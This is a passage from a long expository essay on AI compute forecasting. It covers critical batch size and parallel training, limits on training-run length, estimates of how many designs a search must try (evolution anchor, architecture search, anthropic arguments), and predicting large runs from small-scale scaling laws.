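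McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where this happens. Their gradient noise scale compares how much examples disagree with how strongly they agree. In its simplest form it is

noise scale = variance of the gradient across examples / squared length of the true gradient

The progress from one step, as a fraction of what an infinitely large batch would achieve, is then

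1 / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step. A batch equal to the noise scale gives half the greatest possible progress per step. A batch ten times the noise scale gives 91%, so enlarging it further adds little.

For a complete training run, their theory gives two formulas:

steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch / batch)

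examples = minimum examples × (1 + batch / critical batch)

The critical batch is the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps, and the theory predicts that it roughly equals the noise scale. If a language model needs at least 100 billion tokens to reach some level of skill and has a critical batch of a million tokens, it needs at least 100,000 steps.

| Batch (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed |
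|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1 million | 110 billion |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 200 billion |
| 10 million | 110,000 | 1.1 trillion |

If every step takes the same time, raising the batch size from 100,000 tokens to a million makes the run 5.5 times faster and less than doubles the total computation. Another tenfold increase shortens the run by less than half and multiplies the computation by 5.5. The run needs at least 100,000 steps, however large the batch.

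McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch varies greatly between tasks. It was about 20 for a small network that compressed pictures of house numbers, and at least 10 million for programs playing the team video game Dota 2. It was lower for a one-against-one version of Dota, in which fewer different situations come up. It also typically grew tenfold or more during a run, as the learner got past the easy lessons. Both patterns suggest that a learner that had to learn everything a human adult knows could use very large batches.

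### Newer measurements

For language models, the amount of training text turns out to matter more than the size of the model. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion adjustable numbers. They defined the critical batch as the size at which a run needs 20% more steps than it would if bigger batches saved steps in full proportion. It grew with the quantity of text and hardly at all with the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as a formula in tokens:

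critical batch = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

For GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch of 5.7 million tokens, so training would take about 53,000 steps. For Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, it gives a critical batch of 54 million and about 670,000 steps, though this extrapolates the formula far beyond the small models that Zhang and colleagues trained. Qwen3 had 120 times as much text as GPT-3 but would need only 13 times as many steps. So even if a learner needs vastly more experience than a person, its training need not take proportionally longer.

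The noise scale has proved a poor guide for language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, point out that its derivation assumes the simplest kind of gradient step, whereas language models use a more elaborate method called Adam. They instead measured the critical batch directly, by training saved copies of two partly trained models for another 2 billion tokens at each of several batch sizes and finding the largest batch that did not worsen the results. The critical batch started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. The noise scale had underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. When they increased the batch during training to match this growth, a model reached a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps.

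*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) mentions another flaw in the 2018 formulas. If they were exactly right, a laboratory with limited data would do best with a batch of one, but in practice the best batch grows with the amount of data. Schaipp's fit puts the best batch at 0.667 × (training tokens)^0.566, or about 2 million tokens for a run the size of GPT-3's. This batch gives the best model from a fixed amount of text, so it can be smaller than the critical batch.

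The limit also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the network. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon, a newer optimizer, worked better with large batches than AdamW, a common version of Adam. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compared five optimizers on 1.7 billion tokens of text and found that SOAP did best with smaller batches and Shampoo with the largest. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost no harm from a batch of 2 million tokens in a run of 10.4 billion tokens, although the formula from Zhang and colleagues puts the critical batch for that much text at about 1.2 million.

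Researchers with an unfamiliar design therefore have to test how far it will parallelise, which can take a while. McCandlish and colleagues note that for several years people trained image classifiers and Atari-playing programs with much smaller batches than they could have used, because large batches work only after careful tuning. Finding the best settings can also take a lot of computing. Schaipp reanalysed a set of training runs that had used nearly a million chip-hours, but showed that 28% of the runs would have given nearly the same rule for batch size.

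### Could ten children pool what they learned?

All these measurements come from networks that learn by gradient steps. A brain may learn differently. The researcher who defends 10^14 FLOP/s and a commenter on his post discussed whether the brain's way of learning would allow pooling.

The researcher estimated how long one lifetime of training would take. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II, used about 10^23 FLOP in 14 days. At the same pace, a 30-year lifetime totalling 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days, which is about 80 times faster than real time. He expected more money and better chips to shorten this further, but noted that the estimate holds only if a brain-like learner is as easy to parallelise as AlphaStar.

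The commenter replied that the speed of any single copy hardly matters. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero trained in a few hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at once, each at a reasonable pace of perhaps a twentieth of a second per move. A general AI would have to learn many tasks at least as complicated as Go or Dota, so its critical batch should be huge, and it could use about as much hardware as its owner could supply.

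The commenter's most striking example came from Geiping and colleagues (2021), who trained an image classifier with full batches, meaning that each step used the entire training set. They needed 3,000 steps instead of the usual 117,000. Because each step went through so much data, the training would have taken a 39th of the time only with nearly unlimited computing.

The researcher turned the disagreement into a thought experiment. Suppose there are ten copies of a model equivalent to an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, each copy does something different, such as reading a book about trucks, watching a programme about baking or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. Can a program then merge everything they learned into one model that is no worse than if it had done all ten things in turn? In his post he had assumed the worst case, that the brain's way of learning doesn't allow this.

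The commenter objected that nothing in biology supports this assumption. Animals can't split into copies and merge again, so the fact that they don't isn't evidence that their learning method rules it out. In general, more data gives a learner a better idea of how to change. For example, a person about to enter a maze full of traps could learn from watching other people try it first.

The researcher agreed that pooling is useful, but he didn't know whether it would cut the sequential part of growing up from 30 years to 15, to 5, or to 2, and the exchange didn't settle it. Some lessons have to come in order, since nobody can learn advanced algebra before multiplication.

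The commenter has the stronger argument about animals, but the record of artificial learners is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers have spent years choosing methods that suit graphics chips, so we would expect the methods they ended up with to work well in parallel. A method that learned better but only in sequence would have been slow to test and easy to abandon.

A laboratory can combine pooling with running each copy faster. Suppose that pooling reduces the sequential part to five years, and each copy runs 28 times as fast as a person, the limit for a learner that takes ten learning steps a second. Those five years of learning would then take about two months. A brain-like learner would be slow to train only if it allowed very little pooling and had to take many learning steps a second.

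### When chips wait for each other

With a large enough batch, a laboratory can divide a run among more and more chips. It can give each chip different examples, different layers of the network or a different slice of one layer. In some designs it can also divide up the network's "experts", parts that each handle only some of the tokens. All these methods eventually run into trouble because, as the number of chips rises, each chip does less arithmetic for every number it receives.

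Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how large a training run can get with the chips and methods of 2024 before delays reduce its efficiency. For a three-month run on H100s, efficiency begins to fall at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Beyond about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, the delays make it impossible to finish the run in three months, however many chips are used.

Their formulas also show how quickly a laboratory could finish a smaller run. A larger network needs proportionally more training data. If the batch size and the number of layers stay fixed, doubling the time allowed makes room for twice as many steps, enough to train a network twice as large. This takes four times the computation, because both the network and the data have doubled. The computation in the largest possible run therefore grows with the square of the time allowed, so a run with a hundredth of the computation can finish in a tenth of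 the time.

Applied to the range of estimates for one full education, this rule gives the following times:

| Computation for one run | Shortest efficient time | Absolute minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 15 hours | half an hour |
| 10^27 FLOP | 20 days | 15 hours |
| 10^29 FLOP | 200 days | 6 days |

The times are rough, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their limits could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, which would change the times by a factor of three to ten. But for a learner that parallelises as well as a language model, the central estimate of a lifetime's computation fits easily into a day. That speed-up of about 18,000 would need about 18,000 H100s running at their full rated speed. At 10^27 FLOP, Cotra's median, a 20-day run would need more than half a million H100s.

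Money is likely to run out before the physical limits matter. At September 2024 chip rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

The results depend heavily on how fast the critical batch grows with a run's computation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root (a power of 0.17). They also tried a faster rate reported by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, roughly the cube root (0.33), which raised the efficient limit for a three-month run from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The newer measurements fall in between. If the amount of training text grows with the square root of computation, as it does in runs that use computation most efficiently, the formula from Zhang and colleagues gives a power of about 0.24 and Schaipp's gives 0.28. The times in the table are therefore probably cautious.

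A network wired like a brain might send different traffic between chips. AI Impacts' comparison of communication speeds suggests that the supercomputers of 2015 could not quite have simulated a brain in real time, which makes a speed-up of 80 look doubtful. The researcher who defends 10^14 FLOP/s replied that in the test behind those figures, nearly every message goes from one chip to another. If 400 chips shared a brain, each would handle a cube of tissue about 13.5 millimetres across, and most connections between neurons are shorter than that. A long nerve fibre that branches near its end would also need only one message for all its branches. He estimated that traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than AI Impacts' figures suggest.

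A new method wouldn't reach these speeds straight away. Deep learning took seven years to get from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and in that time engineers built the software and special chips that large runs depend on. Some of that work would carry over, so the researcher guessed that a brain-like method would need three to six years to get from a student's rough code to an efficient large-scale system. Many of the early trials would run on slow software during those years.

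### How long a run is worth waiting for

Chips improve during a long run, which limits how long a run should last. A team that starts later has less time before its deadline but can buy faster machines. If computing per dollar grows at a steady rate and a team keeps the same machines throughout a run, the best length is the time it takes computing per dollar to grow by a factor of about 2.7. At Grace's estimate of tenfold growth every four years, that is 21 months.

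Suppose that a team can afford only a machine as fast as one brain. If it starts a training run now, the run will take 30 years. If it waits five years, the same money will buy a machine almost 18 times as fast, which can finish the run in 20 months. The team would then finish less than seven years from now, 23 years sooner than if it had started at once.

The longest training run worth starting is shorter when computing power grows faster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a growth rate of 4.2 times a year for the largest training runs. If a developer's machines improved that quickly, the limit would be about eight months. Some of the growth may have come from longer runs rather than faster machines, which would make the limit somewhat longer. Better algorithms shorten the limit, because a team that starts later can also use a better design.

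A full-length run should therefore last at most 8 to 21 months, even if the researchers have unlimited patience. To fit thirty years of learning into that time, a learner as efficient as a brain needs a machine 17 to 43 times as fast as a brain.

None of this helps if the learner can't gain experience faster than in real life. A simulated game can run at any speed, and thousands of games can run at once, but a robot that has to pick up real objects and talk to real people must do so in real time. The researcher considered a learner that needs tens of thousands of hours of this experience, all in sequence. Even with an infinitely fast computer, a robot working day and night would take almost three and a half years to complete 30,000 hours.

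He thought this very unlikely. Developers could use videos, books and virtual worlds for most of the training, then add a comparatively small amount of real-world experience at the end. People adapt very quickly in the other direction, learning to get around in virtual reality after a lifetime in the real world. If copies can pool their experience, a hundred robots could also split the 30,000 hours and finish in under two weeks.

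## How many designs must be tried

Once a laboratory can finish a full-length run in a few months, the computation needed for discovery depends mainly on N, the number of full-run equivalents in the search. Estimates of N come from finished searches, because nobody can count the trials in an unfinished one. These searches include research on image recognition, the evolution of animals, programs that design neural networks, and the competition that picks out exceptional people. The estimates range from about a hundredth of a full-run equivalent to 10^17.

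### A million lifetimes

The reader who asked in 2015 whether trial and error would multiply the hardware by ten or a hundred got a much larger answer. The essay's author started from a search that had already succeeded. The networks that had come to dominate image recognition, called convolutional networks, descend from the perceptron, a very simple artificial network of the 1950s. He supposed that 100 researchers had worked on them full time for 40 years, and that each had tested ten designs a year:

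100 × 40 × 10 = 40,000 trials

Vision is only one of the things a brain does. He multiplied by roughly 20, without saying why 20, and rounded the result up to a million. In each trial, an artificial learner would live through ten years. If each learner needs ten graphics chips, and a chip costs $1,000 a year, the search costs

10^6 lifetimes × 10 years × 10 chips × $1,000 = $100 billion

In the same exchange he had equated a brain with 1,000 chips, which would make the search a hundred times more expensive, or $10 trillion. He didn't explain why he switched to ten chips, but he had also guessed that highly efficient future technology could match a brain with about 10^13 operations per second, which is what ten chips supplied in 2015. If that is where the ten came from, the lower total assumes that researchers have very efficient software before they have found the design it is supposed to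 run. His price of $1,000 a year per chip is also optimistic. It works out to 11 cents an hour, the cost of filling one's own data centre with video-game cards. He had earlier used $1 an hour, which would make either total about nine times higher.

The weakest step in his estimate is the assumption that every trial takes a full lifetime of computation. He himself pointed out that most early experiments on image recognition used small networks, and he expected the same of general AI.

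His second, rougher argument points to a much shorter search. Whenever researchers become able to build networks of a certain size, they seem to find out within a few years what such networks can do. He acknowledged that growing investment might explain much of this pattern.

His estimate has a striking corollary. The reader had imagined a company that spends $100 million on 100,000 chips and so owns enough hardware for 100 brains when it succeeds. The author replied that a company able to pay for a million lifetimes would own far more. To get through them in five years, it must run

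10^6 × 10 years / 5 years = 2 million learners at once

He said about a million. On the day the search succeeds, the same machines could run that many copies of the new system at human speed. The number of chips per learner doesn't matter, because it affects the search and the copies equally. The number of copies is the compute multiple M, with ten-year lifetimes and e set to 1, so it is only as reliable as the value of N. If the search takes a thousand lifetimes instead of a million, the machines can run 2,000 copies.

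### The evolution anchor

Evolution is the only search that has certainly produced human-level intelligence. Cotra included it in her 2020 report as the evolution anchor, an estimate of all the computation that animal nervous systems have ever performed. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds. She assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any moment, and that the average one performed 10^4 FLOP/s, about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm:

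10^16 s × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Nematodes account for most of the total computation because there are so many of them. Today's seven billion people perform nearly as much computation as all the nematodes, but people did not exist for most of the 600 million years counted.

The research group Epoch AI notes that PaLM, a large language model from Google, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 17 orders of magnitude less than evolution used. A human lifetime takes about as much computation as that training run, at the central estimate, so evolution used as much as about 10^17 full training runs or lifetimes. Its individual trials were far smaller and more numerous. If the average animal lived for 10^6 seconds, or nearly two weeks, then 10^31 animals have lived, and each one's nervous system performed 10^10 FLOP.

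An older calculation that counts neurons gives a similar result. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates that 10^24 insect neurons are alive at any time, and multiplies by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 10^25. It says that a computer would need to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to repeat a billion years of evolution in one year. But the inputs it lists for the low end, which are 10^25 neurons, one FLOP per second for each, and a billionfold speed-up, give 10^34 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^41 FLOP over the year.

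Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10% of the weight in her forecast, and people mostly use it as an upper bound. Evolution has no foresight, so it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. An engineer who bred programs for intelligence could avoid this waste. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good way to choose. A reduction of 5 orders would leave 10^36 FLOP, which is still out of reach, while 25 would leave 10^16, which a 2015 graphics chip could do in three hours. Because this range is so wide, the upper bound is little help in estimating how much computation is likely to be needed.

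This anchor hardly affected Cotra's forecast either. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which misstates this anchor as 10^45, reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, based on the human brain, barely changes the result.

### The cost of a world

Even as an upper bound, the figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that a program can't work out how an animal's neurons fire without also simulating what the animal senses. A program that reruns evolution therefore has to keep track of a world, much as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board.

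The amount of computation needed depends on how detailed the simulated world must be. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, whereas a £1.2 billion supercomputer built to model the atmosphere runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists an estimate of 10^60 FLOP for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules.

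One reply to Sempere calculates how detailed the animals' surroundings could be within Cotra's total. Her animals perform 10^25 FLOP for each second of evolution, so another 4 × 10^24 FLOP a second for their surroundings would make little difference. Spread over the Earth's surface, that gives every ten-metre square about 10^12 FLOP/s, as much as a good graphics card and probably enough for convincing physics. But it amounts to only 4,000 FLOP/s for each worm's surroundings. Giving every worm a modest graphics card would raise the total by seven orders of magnitude.

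Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world that might produce intelligence, and gave up. They also saw that the anchor is attractive because it is based on what evolution actually took, and that guessing at the simplest sufficient world would lose this advantage. The total of 10^41 is therefore an upper bound only for someone who already believes that a world that takes little computing power to simulate is enough to produce intelligence.

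### Whether evolution was lucky

Better counting can't correct for the fact that everyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities, that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence and that only one in 10^1000 does. In either case, people who ask the question would find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestry.

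If Earth was lucky, 10^41 FLOP is the cost of one attempt that happened to succeed, and a laboratory that repeated the attempt should expect to fail. With a success rate of one in a million, the expected cost would be 10^47. (Six orders of magnitude is also the largest correction for this effect that Ahuja and Schmidt list.)

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails. Someone finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of everyone created. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she should also treat her existence as evidence for hypotheses with more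 people. Tails creates 100 times as many people, which cancels the first factor and makes the odds even.

The self-indication assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence evolves easily. If it does, there are about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as there would be if it were hard to evolve, and that outweighs any evidence to the contrary. But by the same reasoning, anyone who gives any chance at all to the world containing infinitely many people like us must be certain that it does. Many people will take that as a reason to distrust the assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption, the mere fact that humans evolved isn't evidence about how hard it was, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

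One source of evidence is abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses developed memory and tool use independently, as did crows and elephants on later branches. Observers are bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors but not in octopuses, so its presence there suggests that the path from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal probably isn't extremely hard. But the last stretch, from clever animals to humans, happened only once.

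The evidence from crows and elephants is also in doubt because birds and mammals may owe their intelligence to the same accident that made humans possible, the extinction of the dinosaurs. Fossils suggest that land animals' brains stopped growing relative to their bodies during the age of the dinosaurs and started again only after the dinosaurs died out. This explanation doesn't obviously apply to octopuses.

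Timing gives a second kind of evidence. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows as t^n. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and humans appeared with 1.1 billion left, the share of successful planets that succeed this early is

(4.4 / 5.5)^n

For seven hard steps, the probability is 21%. For fifty, it is about one in 70,000, so there were probably only a few hard steps, with at most one of them occurring during the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

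A few steps can still be extremely improbable, though. Shulman and Bostrom use economist Robin Hanson's example of someone who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, where we hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. In the attempts we hear about, a lock that would normally take a million years to open seems to have taken about a quarter of an hour, like the other hard locks. We can therefore use the timing of the steps to limit how many were improbable, but not to tell how improbable each one was.

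For AI, the most important question is which steps in evolution depended on luck. Engineers can ignore any luck in the origin of life or of complex cells, because they already have computers. Luck in the evolution of the first neurons or in the final step to humans would matter more. The evidence from octopuses makes it hard to believe that many lucky steps were needed between those two.

### What fits in a genome

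Some people instead interpret the evolution anchor as the amount of training that a newborn's brain has already received. The usual reply is that the genome is too small to store the results of that training. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits (750 megabytes). A list of the connections in the cortex would need at least 10^15 bits. The genome can therefore contain rules for growing a brain but not a full list of its connections.

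Selection also adds information to the genome very slowly. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of a couple with 16 children, of whom only two survive to reproduce. Reducing 16 to two takes three halvings, so selection adds three bits per generation. At one generation a year, it would add fewer than 2 × 10^9 bits in 600 million years, and each bit would take more than 10^31 FLOP. Nearly all of the computation in the evolution anchor went into running the animals' lives and added no information to the genome.

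*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes an inner algorithm, the brain, from an outer one, natural selection, which changes the brain over generations. Researchers who can write the brain's learning rules themselves don't need to rerun the outer algorithm. This is a good argument for using the lifetime total as the size of one training run.

The genome's small size is a bad argument for a short search. A random 128-bit password fits in 16 bytes, but guessing it takes around 10^38 attempts. A search takes few attempts only when designs that are nearly right work better than designs that are completely wrong, so that the searcher can tell which way to go. Evolution must have had a fair amount of this kind of feedback, since it works by small improvements. It is unclear how much AI researchers have, and the size of the genome doesn't help to answer that.

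### Programs that design networks

Others have drawn the opposite lesson from evolution. They argue that if most of the computation behind human intelligence went into the design, people should leave the search for designs to computers.

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, at Google, used one neural network, the controller, to design others that classify images. For each design, the controller specified the size of each layer and which layers to connect. A chip then trained the design on a standard set of small pictures, and the controller adjusted its later designs according to the accuracy. The search tried 12,800 designs, using 800 chips for 28 days. The best design misclassified 3.65% of the test pictures, slightly fewer than the best comparable human design.

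That is 22,400 chip-days, or 61 chip-years. At $1,000 per chip-year, each trial cost about $5. The 2015 essay had allowed $100,000 per trial.

Even so, the system threw away every network it trained as soon as it had a score. In 2018 Hieu Pham, working with Zoph, Le and others, avoided this by building one large network that contained every candidate as a part. Each new candidate started with numbers trained in earlier candidates. This trick, called weight sharing, cut the search to less than 16 hours on a single chip. But the shared numbers don't suit any one candidate perfectly, so the scores can rank designs in the wrong order.

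Later studies found that the method used to choose which designs to try made little difference. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar (2019) picked designs at random and used weight sharing to score them. This beat the leading method on a language task and came close to it on an image task. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2020) compared eight search methods on five image datasets and found that most struggled to beat the average design drawn at random from the same set of possible designs. They also found that how a network was trained mattered more than its design.

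Random search did so well because people had chosen the components it could combine. Decades of research had shown that these components worked, and almost any combination of them made a decent classifier. So 12,800 is the number of trials it took to refine a type of design that people had already discovered. Nobody has such a set of components for human-level AI. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Jennifer Lin raised this objection to the evolution anchor itself, because rerunning evolution would require a space of possible designs to search and the anchor doesn't include one.

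Newer systems have replaced the controllers and fixed menus of the 2010s. They often have a language model propose changes directly in program code, and some run enough of the research process that they could be called automated researchers. In 2025 a Chinese team led by Yixiu Liu described ASI-Arch, which ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 chip-hours and reported 106 new designs that improved on human ones. Zoph and Le had used 27 times as many chip-hours, on much slower chips. A language model trained on the published research can skip many hopeless ideas, and it can write components that no menu lists. But ASI-Arch worked with small models and kept to one known family of designs (linear attention, a way for a language model to relate words to one another with less computation). For Jet-Nemotron, also in 2025, researchers at Nvidia started from a trained language model, froze much of it and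 searched only for better attention layers, so no trial had to begin from scratch.

All of this means that each trial needs less computing power and that the designs to try are better chosen. But it is weak evidence about how many trials it takes to find a design that isn't a variation on a known one.

### Selecting people

A human lifetime may also be the wrong unit for exceptional ability. In a 2022 discussion of brain efficiency, one participant asked what it takes to produce a world champion at Go. DeepMind's program MuZero takes one training run, while a human champion takes at least the tens of thousands of children who enter full-time Go schools, nearly all of whom fail to become champions. One could also count the hundred million or so people who know the game, or all 1.4 billion people in China, Japan and South Korea. The champion then declines within five or ten years, and the selection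 starts again. At the central estimate for one lifetime's computation, 10^4 to 10^9 lifetimes come to 10^28 to 10^33 FLOP.

Another participant objected that these people weren't all attempts to produce a Go champion. They also cook, do their taxes and see in three dimensions, and MuZero does none of those things. The first participant replied that someone who wants a Go champion doesn't need those abilities but still has to use computing power to get them.

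That is true for Go, but human-level AI covers a broader range of abilities, and selection hardly matters for most of them. Nearly every child learns to talk, so a laboratory that had the brain's design wouldn't need to train 10,000 learners to get one that could hold a conversation.

If the goal is a machine as good as the best scientists, some selection among designs might be necessary, but it has steeply diminishing returns. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 10,000 people is about 3.7 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1.4 billion is about 6 above. Searching 140,000 times as many people less than doubles the lead. A laboratory can also copy the best design it finds, so it only has to do the selection once.

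Picking a champion is also more like training one design many times with different data and settings than like trying many designs, because people have nearly the same genes but very different experiences. It belongs in N only if the laboratory also has to train a design many times.

### Why the numbers are so far apart

The table converts each count into full-run equivalents by dividing the total computation for those designs by 10^24 FLOP. For Zoph and Le, the conversion assumes that their chips ran at their peak speed of about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s throughout.

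| Search | Trials | A typical trial | Total computation (FLOP) | Full-run equivalents (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | 12,800 | Training a small image classifier | 10^22 | 0.01 |
| The 2015 projection | 10^6 | Ten years of a human-like life | 3 × 10^29 | 300,000 |
| Selecting a Go champion | 10^4 to 10^9 | A human upbringing | 10^28 to 10^33 | 10^4 to 10^9 |
| Evolution | 10^31 | The life of a tiny animal | 10^41 | 10^17 |

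Much of the spread comes from where each search started. Zoph and Le started with components that already worked, whereas evolution started without neurons. A laboratory looking for human-level AI starts somewhere in between, probably much closer to Zoph and Le, because it can build on decades of published research and working systems.

Researchers can also use more information from a failure than natural selection does. When an animal dies young, selection removes its genes and keeps no record of what went wrong. A researcher can see where learning stalled in a failed run and fix the cause in the next attempt. This is a strong reason to expect people to need vastly fewer trials than evolution, though we can't infer the number from it.

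The 2015 projection is the most relevant of the four because it is about people doing research, though its figure of 40,000 trials might be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Its assumption about the size of each trial is also a problem. A million trials as small as the average one in Zoph and Le's search would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a brain performs in a human lifetime. A million full-length trials would take 10^30 FLOP, so even a reliable count of designs wouldn't settle the strong claim.

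## Testing designs at small scale

Testing a million designs takes 10^30 FLOP only if every design gets a full lifetime of learning. The researcher who defends 10^14 FLOP/s thinks a project may need as few as one or two full-length runs, plus a great many smaller studies. He believes, for example, that OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once, with settings extrapolated from smaller models, and that this run worked well enough. He adds that a flawed run isn't necessarily wasted, because developers may be able to repair a partly trained model instead of starting again.

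OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), fits his account of a single run. A bug left some test material in the training text, and OpenAI kept the model because retraining would have cost too much. The paper also describes seven smaller versions with 125 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. All eight trained on the same amount of text, so the seven smaller ones together took about a seventh as much computation as GPT-3.

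But GPT-3 had nearly the same architecture as its predecessor, GPT-2. Most of the search for a design was already over, so the example mainly shows that developers can enlarge a familiar design in one attempt. It also sits awkwardly with the researcher's other views. He assumes that a brain-like learner would differ so much from today's neural networks that their rules about size and data wouldn't apply to it, yet OpenAI relied on those rules to extrapolate. (He could answer that a new kind of learner would follow rules of its own, which researchers would discover by training small ones.)

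### A ladder of trials

Suppose researchers start with 10,000 designs and test each one using 1/100,000 of the computation of a full run. They keep the best tenth, test each of those with ten times as much computation, and repeat until they have tested ten designs at 1/100 of a full run. The best of the ten gets the full run.

| Trials | Size of each trial | Full-run equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1/100,000 | 0.1 |
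| 1,000 | 1/10,000 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1/1,000 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1/100 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **11,111** | | **1.4** |

Running the same number of trials at full length would take nearly 8,000 times as much computing. On a machine that completes a full run in 30 days, the 11,110 smaller trials take 12 days in total.

The computation in a run is roughly proportional to the size of the network times the amount of experience. If researchers shrink both equally, the smallest trial, at about 1/100,000 of the full computation, uses a network 1/316 of full size with five weeks of experience instead of thirty years. A trial at 1/100 of the full computation uses a network a tenth of full size with three years of experience. Researchers can't judge such learners by giving them an adult's job, so they need an early measurement that predicts how the full-sized learner will turn out.

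### How a small run predicts a large one

For language models, the usual measurement is the loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power law as the model, the training text or the computation grows. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers call such a rule a scaling law, and a common form is

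L(C) = a × C^b + c

L(C) is the loss after training with C operations. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of computation can remove because nobody can predict text perfectly.

To forecast a large run, researchers train several small models by the same method, fit a, b and c to their losses, and put the large run's computation into the formula. Suppose runs of 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP end with losses of 4.00, 3.60 and 3.28. With c equal to 2, the reducible part is 2.00, 1.60 and 1.28, so it falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in computation. At 10^24 FLOP it would be 0.52, so the forecast loss is 2.52.

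GPT-3's loss stayed close to the earlier trend for another two orders of magnitude. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more demanding test. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code shortly after the training run began, without using any of the run's results. It accurately predicted the loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation.

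OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, this time from models that used at most 1/1,000 as much computation. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

These forecasts cover a larger jump in scale than the ladder's largest, which is from 1/100 of a full run to a full run. But OpenAI was forecasting a single method at different sizes, while a ladder is used to choose between different designs. A forecast accurate enough for planning one run may be too rough to show which of two good designs is better.

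### Finding the right settings

A trial can also fail because researchers chose the wrong hyperparameters. These are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the network. Bad settings make a good design look bad, and settings that suit a small network can fail badly in a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened the layers of a simple image classifier from 256 units to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold. At the narrowest network's best learning rate, the widest network performed very badly or failed to train at all.

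They rescaled the settings so that the best values stay the same as the network grows. A sum of random numbers shows the idea. If each number is typically about 1 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, 100 of them typically add up to about 10 in size, and 10,000 of them to about 100. Dividing by 10 keeps the first total near 1 but leaves the second near 10. Dividing by the square root of the number of terms keeps both near 1.

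Yang and colleagues derived rules of this kind for each layer's starting values and learning rate. A team sets up the large network according to the rules, tunes a small version, and copies its settings to the large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. Tuning took 7% as much computing as the large run.

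Tuning at small scale doesn't always save so much computing power. For BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, tuning a small version took as much computing power as one full training run of the large model. These rules don't work for settings that keep a network from memorising its training data, and a learner that doesn't learn by gradient steps would need new rules.

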